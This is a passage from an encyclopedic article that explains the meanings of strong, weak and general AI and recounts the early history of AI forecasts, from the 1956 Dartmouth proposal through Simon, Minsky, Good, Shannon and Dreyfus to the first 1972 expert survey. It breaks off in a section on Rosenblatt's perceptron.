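# Strong and Weak AI, and the Recurring Belief That General Machine Intelligence Is Near

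## What "strong AI", "weak AI" and "general AI" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people or animals do them. For most of its history, the field produced systems that handle one kind of problem, such as playing chess or planning a route. But since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956, many AI researchers have wanted a machine with the whole range of human intellectual ability, and time and again, many of them have believed it was near. Such a machine is called "strong AI", "general AI", "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). These names are not interchangeable, and "strong AI" has two largely unrelated meanings.

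### Minds

The older meanings of "weak AI" and "strong AI" come from the philosopher Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, since a theory of thinking written as a program is more precise and easier to test. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands what it reads, and its program also explains how people understand. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he thought strong AI was false. He argued against it by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read.

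Strictly speaking, strong AI in Searle's sense is a thesis rather than a machine, so it makes no sense to ask when it will arrive. Searle himself, however, sometimes uses the phrase for the attempt to build a mind.

Textbooks have since moved the line slightly. In the textbook chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, Russell and Norvig define "weak AI" as the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and "strong AI" as the hypothesis that machines that act this way would really be thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Artificial Intelligence* draws the distinction in much the same place. Russell and Norvig ask whether an artificial mind is more like artificial urea, which is urea because it has all the right physical properties, or an artificial Picasso, which is not a Picasso no matter what it looks like. They add that most AI researchers don't care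 about this question as long as the program works.

### Breadth

In popular use, and in a fair amount of academic use, "weak" and "strong" have different meanings from Searle's. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, calls AI weak when it is narrower than human intelligence, for instance because it can do only a fixed computational task, and strong when it comes closer to human intelligence in flexibility or generality. His examples of weak AI are chess computers and route planners. He thinks chatbots that converse and write on many subjects show that strong AI is "increasingly becoming a reality". A reader using Searle's definition would misread this as a claim that chatbots are turning out to have minds.

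"Narrow AI" and "general AI" are safer terms for distinguishing systems by the range of tasks they can do. Narrow AI is a system for one task or a small set of tasks. General AI is a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Published definitions differ on how well it must do that work, and compared with whom.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, distinguish the breadth of a system's abilities from their depth, meaning how well it does whatever it does. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks very high on their scale of depth, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, ranks at the top, but both are narrow. Their "competent" general AI must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a test of written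 English would compare the system only with people who can write English. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at a well-educated adult and list ten cognitive abilities, among them reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, so excellence at mathematics cannot make up for an inability to store new memories. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, use a different list of ten and propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

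These definitions set different standards. A machine could plausibly beat the typical school-leaver at ten mental abilities well before it outperformed people at most paid work, particularly if that includes physical work such as plumbing. The definitions by Morris and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues don't require physical skill. Two people who give different dates for "AGI" may therefore expect the same progress but define the term differently.

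"General AI" is best read as the upper end of a scale, because no sharp line separates it from narrow AI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents by generality, and only agents at the top level can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks.

### Four cases

Whether a thing has a mind and how much it can do are separate questions, and every combination of answers is at least conceivable.

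Searle's example of something narrow and mindless is an adding machine, which he writes understands "exactly nothing". Deep Blue, a more skilled example, could beat nearly anyone at chess, but few people suppose that it knew it was playing.

A machine that could do any office job, prove theorems and give good advice about a divorce, but had no understanding or experience, would be general AI without a mind. Searle's position implies that a machine with only the right program could be like this, however capable the program made it. Morris and colleagues, approaching the question from engineering, also hold that a system can count as AGI without being conscious or thinking in a human-like way.

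Human beings have both breadth and minds, and Hendrycks and colleagues call them the only existing example of general intelligence. A machine might come to have both, and even Searle does not rule that out. He holds that brains are machines that think, and that an artifact with the same causal powers as a brain would think too, but he denies that running a program is enough for thinking.

A mouse is an example of the remaining case, a mind with narrow abilities. It sees, feels pain and wants food, so most people would say it has a mind of some kind. Searle credits animals as well as people with intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something. But a mouse can do almost none of the intellectual work that people do, so its abilities are narrow by human standards, though not as narrow as a chess program's.

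It may turn out that no machine can handle so wide a range of problems without understanding them. That would be a discovery about how minds and abilities are related, and "strong" and "general" would still mean different things. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025), which proposes tests for consciousness in machines, treats consciousness and general intelligence as "somewhat orthogonal": a general AI might fail the tests, and a system well short of general AI might pass some of them. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey of the field, calls AGI "fundamentally different" from strong AI, a term it reserves for machines with real mental states.

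Forecasts of "strong AI" are almost always about breadth, meaning a machine that can do what people can do. Morris and colleagues describe AGI as tied to a prediction that AI is moving toward greater generality. One practical reason for this focus is that anyone can check whether a machine does a certain job, whereas scientists have no agreed way to tell whether it is conscious, so a dated forecast of machine consciousness would be very hard to judge right or wrong. There are exceptions. Under one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a strong AI "would have to be conscious". It helps to check how a forecaster defines the term before considering the predicted year.

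### Symbols and networks

Researchers who want general AI have disagreed from early on about how to achieve it. They have tended to form research camps, groups that share a method and believe it is the best one. Two of these camps dominate the history of the field.

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements and reasons by applying rules to them. A programmer might enter "a robin is a bird" and "birds can fly", along with a rule of inference that lets the program conclude that robins can fly. People can inspect every step, and the program can chain thousands of steps without error. The approach depends on seeing the computer as more than a calculator. The award citation printed with Newell and Simon's lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* credits the two, who were leading figures in symbolic AI, with helping to develop the idea of the computer as a manipulator of "symbolic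 structures" and not only of numerical data. Exceptions are a persistent difficulty for symbolic AI. Penguins and robins with broken wings are birds that cannot fly, and a programmer who adds a clause for each exception soon thinks of another. Russell and Norvig call the inability to capture everything in logical rules the qualification problem.

Connectionism is inspired by the brain. A connectionist system is a network of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit pushes another towards switching on or off. In the interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton, one of the approach's best-known champions, explained it to Yascha Mounk using the problem of deciding whether a picture contains a bird. A grey image a thousand pixels wide and a thousand high is a million brightness values. A unit with positive weights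 from three pixels in a column and negative weights from the three pixels to their right will switch on where the left side is brighter than the right, so it detects a small piece of edge. Units in the next layer respond to combinations of edges that might be a beak or an eye, and units above those respond to a beak and an eye in the right positions for a head.

The network can learn these detectors, so nobody has to write them by hand. The weights start out random. In the simplest scheme, which Hinton offers only as an illustration, the program increases one weight slightly, checks on a few hundred pictures whether the answers got better or worse, and adjusts that weight accordingly. With a billion weights this would take far too long, so working systems calculate how to change all the weights together to improve the answers. Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, is connectionism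 with many layers.

In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe the dispute between the symbolic and neural-network camps as a disagreement over the essence of intelligence. The symbolic camp sees it as step-by-step reasoning, while their own camp sees it as learning useful internal representations from data. They illustrate the advantage they see in learning with the words "Tuesday" and "Thursday". To a symbolic program, these are two marks with no inner structure, related only by statements that link them to other symbols. A trained network represents each as a long list of activity levels, and if the lists are similar, much of what it has learned about Tuesday carries over to Thursday without anyone stating the connection. This is one side's account, since all three won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. They do acknowledge that deep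 learning still had to meet some challenges, including tasks that people solve by a deliberate sequence of steps. The dispute also extends to the human mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connectionism interests philosophers because it offers an alternative to the view that the mind is something like a digital computer processing a symbolic language.

### Dates, and two ways of getting them wrong

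A timeline is a forecast of when general AI, or a stated milestone toward it, will arrive. The crudest timelines give a single year, which is easy to remember but hard to grade, because "by 2040" might be the forecaster's best guess, the earliest date that would not shock them, or a date by which they feel nearly certain it will have happened.

A more careful timeline gives a median and a range. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. A 90% range usually leaves a 5% chance that it happens before the range starts and a 5% chance that it happens after the range ends, or never. For example, a forecaster might give a median of 2040 and a 90% range of 2029 to 2100. Ranges for AI are often lopsided like this one, because they can't start earlier than the present. Surveys also use "median" to mean the middle answer among many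 people. A hundred experts who all say 2045 have the same median as a hundred whose answers are spread evenly between 2027 and 2063, so the median alone doesn't show how much the experts disagree.

Forecasters are well calibrated if about 90% of the events to which they give a 90% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. People can be poorly calibrated in more than one way, and the vague criticism that AI forecasters are "too optimistic" tends to obscure the differences.

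If a forecaster gives accurate 90% ranges for the dates of twenty milestones, about eighteen of the dates should fall inside them. If only ten do, with five milestones arriving before their ranges and five after, the forecaster is overconfident, because the ranges are much too narrow. But the forecaster is not over-optimistic, because the misses are evenly split and over-optimism means forecasting dates that are systematically too early. The term applies only to dates, so someone who dreads general AI can still be over-optimistic about when it will come. The remedy for this forecaster's overconfidence is to widen the ranges and leave the medians where they are.

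Suppose a colleague forecasts the same milestones. Eighteen of the twenty dates fall inside the colleague's ranges, but seventeen of the twenty come later than the colleague's median. A fair coin lands heads seventeen or more times in twenty only about once in eight hundred attempts, so this is unlikely to be bad luck. The colleague is over-optimistic but not overconfident, and should move the medians later.

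General AI will arrive only once, if at all, so nobody can score a forecaster on twenty arrivals. The evidence has to come from nearer milestones or from many people's guesses about the same event. Unlike coin tosses, the errors in these forecasts are not independent. If AI as a whole moves faster than a forecaster expected, most of the milestones will come early together, and twenty misses may be little more than a single mistake about the pace of progress.

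## The founders' forecasts and their early critics, 1956–1972

### A summer at Dartmouth

In August 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, proposed that ten men spend two months there the following summer studying "artificial intelligence". His co-proposers were Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

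The founders thought a summer's work could bring "a significant advance" on one or more of four problems: getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They did not promise an intelligent machine by September or give any date for one. Their optimism shows more in their account of the obstacles. They conceded that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

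Those machines had very little memory. The IBM 701, which Rochester had helped to design, had 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) point out in *AI prediction case study 1* that anyone who expected intelligence from such a computer had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

The research camps had not yet separated. The proposal's section on language treats much of human thought as the manipulation of words by rules, an early form of the idea behind symbolic AI. The next section covers how networks of artificial neurons might form concepts. Minsky, later known as a critic of simple neural networks, had written his doctoral thesis on them and built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets.

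Armstrong and colleagues think the plan looked sensible in 1955. The organisers were used to tackling complicated problems by building a simple model and then improving it, and this seemed to call for the same approach. Computers could already do mathematics that required a highly skilled person, so there was little reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be much harder. (The discovery that tasks hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.) But they think a careful critic could have objected at the time, because philosophers had long pointed out how subtle the mind is, and the early successes of formal models might have come from picking the easiest problems first.

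Fifty years later, McCarthy said that the workshop fell short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought". The remark is quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

The optimists could point to the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's derivation of mathematics from a few logical axioms. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, working at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, described the program in 1956.

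A computer could in principle find any such proof by trying every sequence of legal steps until one ended in the right formula. In practice, there are too many sequences to try. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he finished in 1960, Minsky wrote that searching every path through checkers would involve around 10^40 move choices, and through chess around 10^120. He added that even a computer made from every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search chess this way. So a program needs heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten the search but sometimes fail.

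The Logic Theorist's main heuristic was to work backwards from the formula it had to prove. It first looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would turn into the target if other expressions replaced its variables. If it found none, it tried to replace the target with a formula that might be easier to prove. When it knew a theorem of the form "A implies B" in which B matched the target, it tried to prove A. When the target had the form "A implies C", it could also take a known theorem "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C".

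One of the first theorems in the book, (p → not-p) → not-p, states that a proposition is false if it implies its own falsehood. One axiom is (A or A) → A. Substituting not-p for A gives (not-p or not-p) → not-p. Whitehead and Russell define "p → q" as "not-p or q", so (not-p or not-p) can be rewritten as p → not-p, which gives the theorem. Exhaustive search would eventually have reached the same proof, after generating a great many useless formulas.

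The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the program's inventors had not expected its proof of theorem 2.85, which was new and better than the existing one.

The Logic Theorist's heuristics came mostly from its designers' introspection and were closely tied to logic. For their next program, Newell, Shaw and Simon asked college sophomores to think aloud while they solved logic problems, and tried to reproduce what the students said and wrote. They called the result the General Problem Solver, or GPS, and presented a paper on it in Paris in June 1959. The magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed the paper the next month.

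GPS works on any problem you can state in terms of objects and operators, where an operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. Its central heuristic, means-ends analysis, is to find the difference between what you have and what you want, then find something that reduces that kind of difference. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrate it with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school, an example that uses all three of GPS's types of goal.

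1. The first goal is to transform one object into another: "son at home" into "son at school". Comparing the two shows a difference, distance.
2. This creates a second kind of goal, to reduce a difference. A car reduces distance, so driving is a relevant operator.
3. That creates a third kind of goal, to apply an operator. But driving requires a working car, and this one won't start.
4. The parent therefore has a new goal of the first type, to transform a car that doesn't work into one that does. The difference is a dead battery, a repair shop can replace batteries, and the shop doesn't know that anyone needs one. That is a difference of communication, which a telephone reduces.

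Picking up the telephone lets the parent call the shop, get the battery, and drive to school. The same three goals recur at each level, so a short program can produce a long chain of reasoning.

The same cycle works in logic. Suppose GPS has "R and (not-P implies Q)" and must reach "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so it applies a rule that swaps them. The bracket still contains "implies" where the target has "or", so it applies another rule that turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q". Finally, it swaps P and Q to match the target.

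The three called the program general because they had separated its heuristics from the subject matter, so the same core could work on logic, trigonometry or algebra once someone supplied the relevant definitions. In chess the objects would be positions and the operators legal moves, and in programming the objects would be the contents of a computer's memory and the operators its instructions. If all problem solving has this form, a program that handles the form well needs only the definitions for each new subject.

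For each subject, a person had to give the General Problem Solver the objects, the operators, a table showing which operators affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by importance. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought a program could easily work out the table for logic on its own by comparing the two sides of each rule. But logic has only a dozen rules, and nobody has a complete list of the rules for an everyday task such as getting a child to school. They also acknowledged that reducing a goal to subgoals is only a heuristic, and that no chess or checkers program yet written made essential use of it.

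### The ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed the banquet of a conference of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, with a talk that he and Newell had prepared together. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, distinguish well-structured problems, in which the goal is a number and a known procedure will reach it, from the ill-structured ones that fill an executive's day, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Computers had so far helped only with the first. Heuristic programs, they argued, would open up the second. They warned their audience that successful programs of this sort were "still very few", and then predicted that within ten years

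- a digital computer "will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules keep it out;
- a digital computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a digital computer will write music that critics credit with "considerable aesthetic value";
- most psychological theories will be computer programs, or qualitative descriptions of what such programs are like.

The talk also contains an undated forecast of general AI. Simon told the audience that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as people have ever applied their minds to. Muehlhauser reads this, alongside the four dated predictions, as optimism about the next few decades.

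None of the four predictions came true by 1967. The Conversable Economist, a blog that reprints long extracts from the talk, dates the fulfillment of the chess prediction to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games. That took forty years instead of ten. There is no agreed date for the fulfillment of the theorem prediction. A reasonable candidate is 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. However, the prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem, and a person had thought of this one.

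It is even harder to say when the music prediction was fulfilled, because that depends on which critics one asks and how much they have to like the music. Simon reported in the talk that a competent judge had found compositions by a computer at the University of Illinois aesthetically interesting, so he may have thought this prediction was nearly fulfilled already.

The psychology prediction mattered more to Simon than it might seem. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him insisting that the computer was not a metaphor for the mind, and that a program that simulates thought is a theory of thought, just as a set of differential equations is a theory in physics. By that standard, the prediction never came true. According to Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Simon was disappointed in his last years to see his kind of psychology give way first to connectionism and then to neuroscience.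 Connectionist theories are not the programs Simon had in mind, though they are often computer programs too, and a lenient judge might count them.

Gobet recalls that Deep Blue's victory both pleased and disappointed Simon, who had wanted selective, human-like search to win rather than brute force. Simon defended his ten-year forecast by remarking that thirty years instead of ten is a small factor to be wrong by, but the victory came thirty years late, after forty years in all, so the factor was four. In an email exchange about the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons, adding, "Some people never seem to learn."

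The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once in a letter to the journal that had printed Simon and Newell's talk. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) advised forecasters to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Simon and Newell summarised his complaint in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, writing that he thought their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and proposed to answer each charge in turn.

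### Twenty years, a generation, 1978

In 1960, Simon made his best-known forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". The sentence, which sounds like a prediction of general AI by 1980, comes from a discussion of jobs, and the next one limits the consequences he expected. He wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in moving things about in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

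Comparative advantage is an idea from economics. Suppose a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person, but only twice as much gardening. If machine time is scarce, its owner still does best to use it for bookkeeping and hire a gardener, even though the machine is better at both. Muehlhauser thinks Simon's appeal to this idea makes it unclear whether Simon was forecasting anything like general AI. The passage does show that Simon didn't expect people to be out of work in 1980. But comparative advantage applies even when machines can do everything better, and Simon introduces his twenty-year claim with the word "technologically", before he turns to the economics. So the qualification is mainly about which jobs would go to machines. It doesn't weaken his technical claim that machines would be able to do any of them, which was badly wrong.

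I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former codebreaker, was unusual in giving ranges as well as dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if one was built within a century at all, would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about thirteen to thirty years. He thought that once a good enough machine existed, people could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

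In 1962 I. J. Good predicted that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978 and cost about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. He based his reasoning on evolution more than on logic programs. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so he concluded that most of the work must lie in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to the baby, and from the baby to Newton, would be mostly a matter of expense. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not arrive before 2000. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

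In 1962 Good expected the machine in sixteen years, and in 1970 he expected it in twenty-four. His descriptions of it vary a little, so the comparison is rough, but his second date was about sixteen years later than his first. To his credit, he revised his forecast in print and in the right direction, though even 2004, the end of his 1970 range, was too early.

Minsky's published forecasts were less precise. In 1961, Minsky, who was then 33 and died in 2016, wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon's group agreed. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation of 25 or 30 years would put this in the mid-1990s.

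Minsky's technical writing is more cautious. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* he admits that the theorems machines had proved were "of rather undistinguished character", and doubts that any one simple mechanism could give an efficient general problem solver. He discusses hill-climbing, in which a program makes small changes to its settings and keeps those that improve its score. On hard problems most small changes leave the score unchanged, so the program has no basis for choosing among them. The same survey nonetheless places its readers "on the threshold of an era" that intelligent machines would strongly influence and might dominate. Minsky evidently knew in detail what was missing and expected people to supply it fairly soon.

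The founders' emphasis on chess helps explain this. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, in a history that Muehlhauser quotes, describe the early researchers as convinced that a few great principles lie behind all intelligent behaviour and could be isolated in chess as well as anywhere. On that assumption, progress at chess is progress towards all other intelligent behaviour, but Deep Blue later showed that it is not.

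### "Three to eight years"

The most extreme forecast of the period is attributed to Minsky, who may never have made it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot in California. In it, Minsky promises a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years", and says it would reach genius level a few months later. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this too optimistic and said they needed fifteen years.

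Minsky denied having said it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. He also said that Darrach described watching the robot go from office to office, although nobody had demonstrated anything to him. Muehlhauser points out errors that anyone can check. Darrach spells the robot's name "Shaky" and gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. He also writes that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from earth, but another AI historian, Daniel Crevier, reports that it could barely manage a straight corridor.

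Minsky's memory may also be unreliable. He later recalled that around 1970 he agreed with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky saying this dates from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy saying anything similar dates from 1977. So wide a range is also hard to reconcile with Minsky's 1967 forecast of "within a generation". Still, a disputed quotation in such a careless article is poor evidence of what anyone believed, and the 1967 forecast, which Minsky wrote himself, is enough to show his optimism.

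### Doubts at Bell Labs

Some computer experts expected much less. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but on a panel at MIT in 1961 he gave several reasons for thinking that the computers of the day were a long way from human thought.

Optimists liked to argue that a computer can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can imitate it. Shannon agreed, but added that the imitation might be far slower than the original, and that someone would first have to describe the brain exactly and in full, which nobody could do. The argument therefore shows that a thinking program is possible, but not how to write one.

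Shannon also compared the hardware of computers and brains. One wrong connection usually makes a computer malfunction, while the brain has wiring that looks partly random and keeps working when many of its parts fail. Computers mostly did one small operation at a time, but large numbers of neurons are active at once. He concluded that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components carry out each function together and no single component has an easily described job. He thought such a machine might be very hard to invent.

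This is close to how a trained neural network works, though today's networks run as programs on fairly conventional digital chips. In 1963 Shannon wrote that the brain had some ten billion neurons (the modern figure is 86 billion), while the simulated networks of his time had a few thousand. Without a breakthrough in neurophysiology, he expected nothing spectacular from these networks for a decade or two. He was more hopeful about heuristic programming. He thought the prospect of machines becoming cleverer than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened.

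Shannon's colleague John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, lectured at the same event. He began by saying that he was no expert on computers, then went through the limitations of existing programs. McCarthy told him that Pierce was right about present applications but that his general picture was "almost completely false", because it was static and based on practices that were already becoming outdated. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted".

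Minsky then said that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might need only more memory to be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. He was also willing to bet that the 704 could read printed letters faster than a human. "These are nice bets," Pierce answered, "but how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

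McCarthy had a point, because what programs can't do this year is weak evidence of what they will be unable to do in ten, and critics have often had to withdraw items from their lists of such limits. But Pierce's question was the right one to ask, since neither McCarthy nor Minsky had offered a way to estimate when something possible would be achieved.

Others were cautious too. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider expected perhaps fifteen years in which people and computers would think best together, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In the business press, Burck stressed "the colossal job that remains to be done" in *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (1964).

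Some doubters had poor reasons. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in a 1961 book that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem states that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser found no answer in the book to the obvious objection that if the theorem doesn't stop brains from being intelligent, it needn't stop machines either.

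### Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence"

The most thorough attack came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. RAND, where Newell and Shaw had written their programs, hired him for the summer of 1965 to assess the field. The man who hired him had expected an impartial review, but Dreyfus's report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", compared AI researchers to people trying to turn lead into gold.

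Dreyfus's simplest argument was against extrapolating from early success. He saw striking early results on easy cases in game playing, theorem proving and translation, followed by much slower progress on hard ones. Researchers took the early results as the first step on a continuous path to general intelligence, an inference that critics later named the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus was right about the programs of 1965. His argument is less useful as a general rule, because some early successes do lead to further progress, and it offers no way to identify them in advance.

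His other arguments concern what people do that the programs did not. A strong chess player doesn't run through thousands of moves. Something about the position draws the player's attention to one part of the board, and the player starts to calculate only after that. Dreyfus, borrowing a phrase from William James, attributed this to "fringe consciousness", a background awareness of many things that one isn't explicitly considering. He was largely right about people, and Simon himself later did influential research on how chess experts recognise patterns. But a machine need not play chess the same way, as Deep Blue showed by searching enormous numbers of positions.

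He also argued that people see what is essential in a problem before they search for an answer, whereas a program had to find it by trial and error or get it from the programmer. GPS supports this claim, since its programmers supplied the list of differences and ranked them by importance. The same ability lets people settle on one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, because the situation makes the others irrelevant. Shannon had similarly written in 1963 that good translation would require some primitive notion of meaning. The problem proved as hard as they both thought, and programmers did not solve it by writing rules for context.

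Four assumptions underlie these points, and some have held up better than others. Dreyfus accused the field of treating them as axioms, both in the report and in *What Computers Can't Do*, the 1972 book he developed from it.

| Assumption | Dreyfus's objection | How the objection has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Biological: the brain works by something like on/off switches | Neurons fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but their timing and action also have continuous features | Correct, but few AI researchers still relied on the assumption by the early 1970s |
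| Psychological: the mind follows formal rules for handling symbols | Even explicit reasoning depends on an informal background of habits, skills and common sense | Well, as a criticism of early symbolic AI; robotics researchers and connectionists took up similar ideas in the 1980s |
| Epistemological: all knowledge can be put in formal terms | Much of what people know is know-how that nobody can state | Well against hand-written rules; learned networks get round it without anyone stating the knowledge |
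| Ontological: the world consists of independent facts | Facts have meaning only within a situation and a set of purposes | Still a matter for philosophers |

McCarthy answered the third objection by saying that a machine might represent everything in symbols whether or not people do. This is a fair answer in principle, but nobody managed to build such a representation.

Most of the response to Dreyfus's 1965 report was personal. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, dismissed a third of it as gossip, and Simon resented seeing RAND's name on "that garbage". Dreyfus later recalled that AI researchers at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, by his own account the only AI researcher who ate with him, thought his colleagues were behaving childishly. Dreyfus had reported with relish that a ten-year-old had beaten a leading chess program, so Papert arranged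 for him to play a newer one, Mac Hack. Dreyfus lost, and the AI researchers greatly enjoyed it, although he had never claimed that computers would be unable to play chess.

Muehlhauser began the report expecting little from Dreyfus, a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger, but judged his criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that the field's few replies often misstated Dreyfus's claims, and that Dreyfus's wording made this easier. Dreyfus often writes that something is impossible for a "digital computer" when he means one programmed with explicit symbols and rules. Several of those statements are now false if read literally, because neural networks that learn from examples run on digital computers, but most are still correct in the narrower sense he intended.

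Muehlhauser guesses that, as an outsider at the time, he might well have shared the optimism of people like Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly by talking to them. With more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he reads Dreyfus knowing what happened next.

### What other researchers expected

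The forecasts that people still quote come from a handful of men. The great majority of early AI papers contain no forecast of when general AI might arrive, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about the subject.

The first known survey of experts dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 (the figures total 101% because of rounding). Nearly three quarters expected it to take longer than Simon had forecast in 1960.

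The survey came after Simon and Newell's ten years had run out in 1967, and by the early 1970s many researchers were finding that methods that worked on simplified problems did not carry over to larger ones. The respondents may have been more hopeful in 1960. It also seems that no one asked how confident they were, so an answer of "more than 50 years" could come from someone who was nearly sure or someone who was guessing.

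Most ordinary researchers were also too optimistic, though less so than the famous forecasters. About 59% of the respondents expected human-level machines within fifty years, or by 2022.

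## Perceptrons against symbols: the first contest between camps

While Newell and Simon were writing programs that reasoned with symbols, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, was trying to produce intelligence with a network that learned from examples, which he called the perceptron. By the early 1960s he and Marvin Minsky, who had attended the same high school, were arguing about it at scientific conferences. By 1970 the symbolic camp had won so thoroughly that few people still worked on neural networks, though today's chatbots descend from that research.

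### Rosenblatt's machine

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, set out to explain how a brain senses and stores information, and how the stored information affects recognition and behaviour. His group then built a machine based on these ideas, the Mark I. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the machine in detail, partly from interviews with people who took part in the dispute.

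The Mark I had a "retina" of 400 light sensors connected to 512 association units. Each association unit took signals from up to 40 sensors over fixed wires, which the builders had connected largely at random. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only these last connections could change. Each adjustable weight was a dial with its own electric motor, and 512 of them filled a room.

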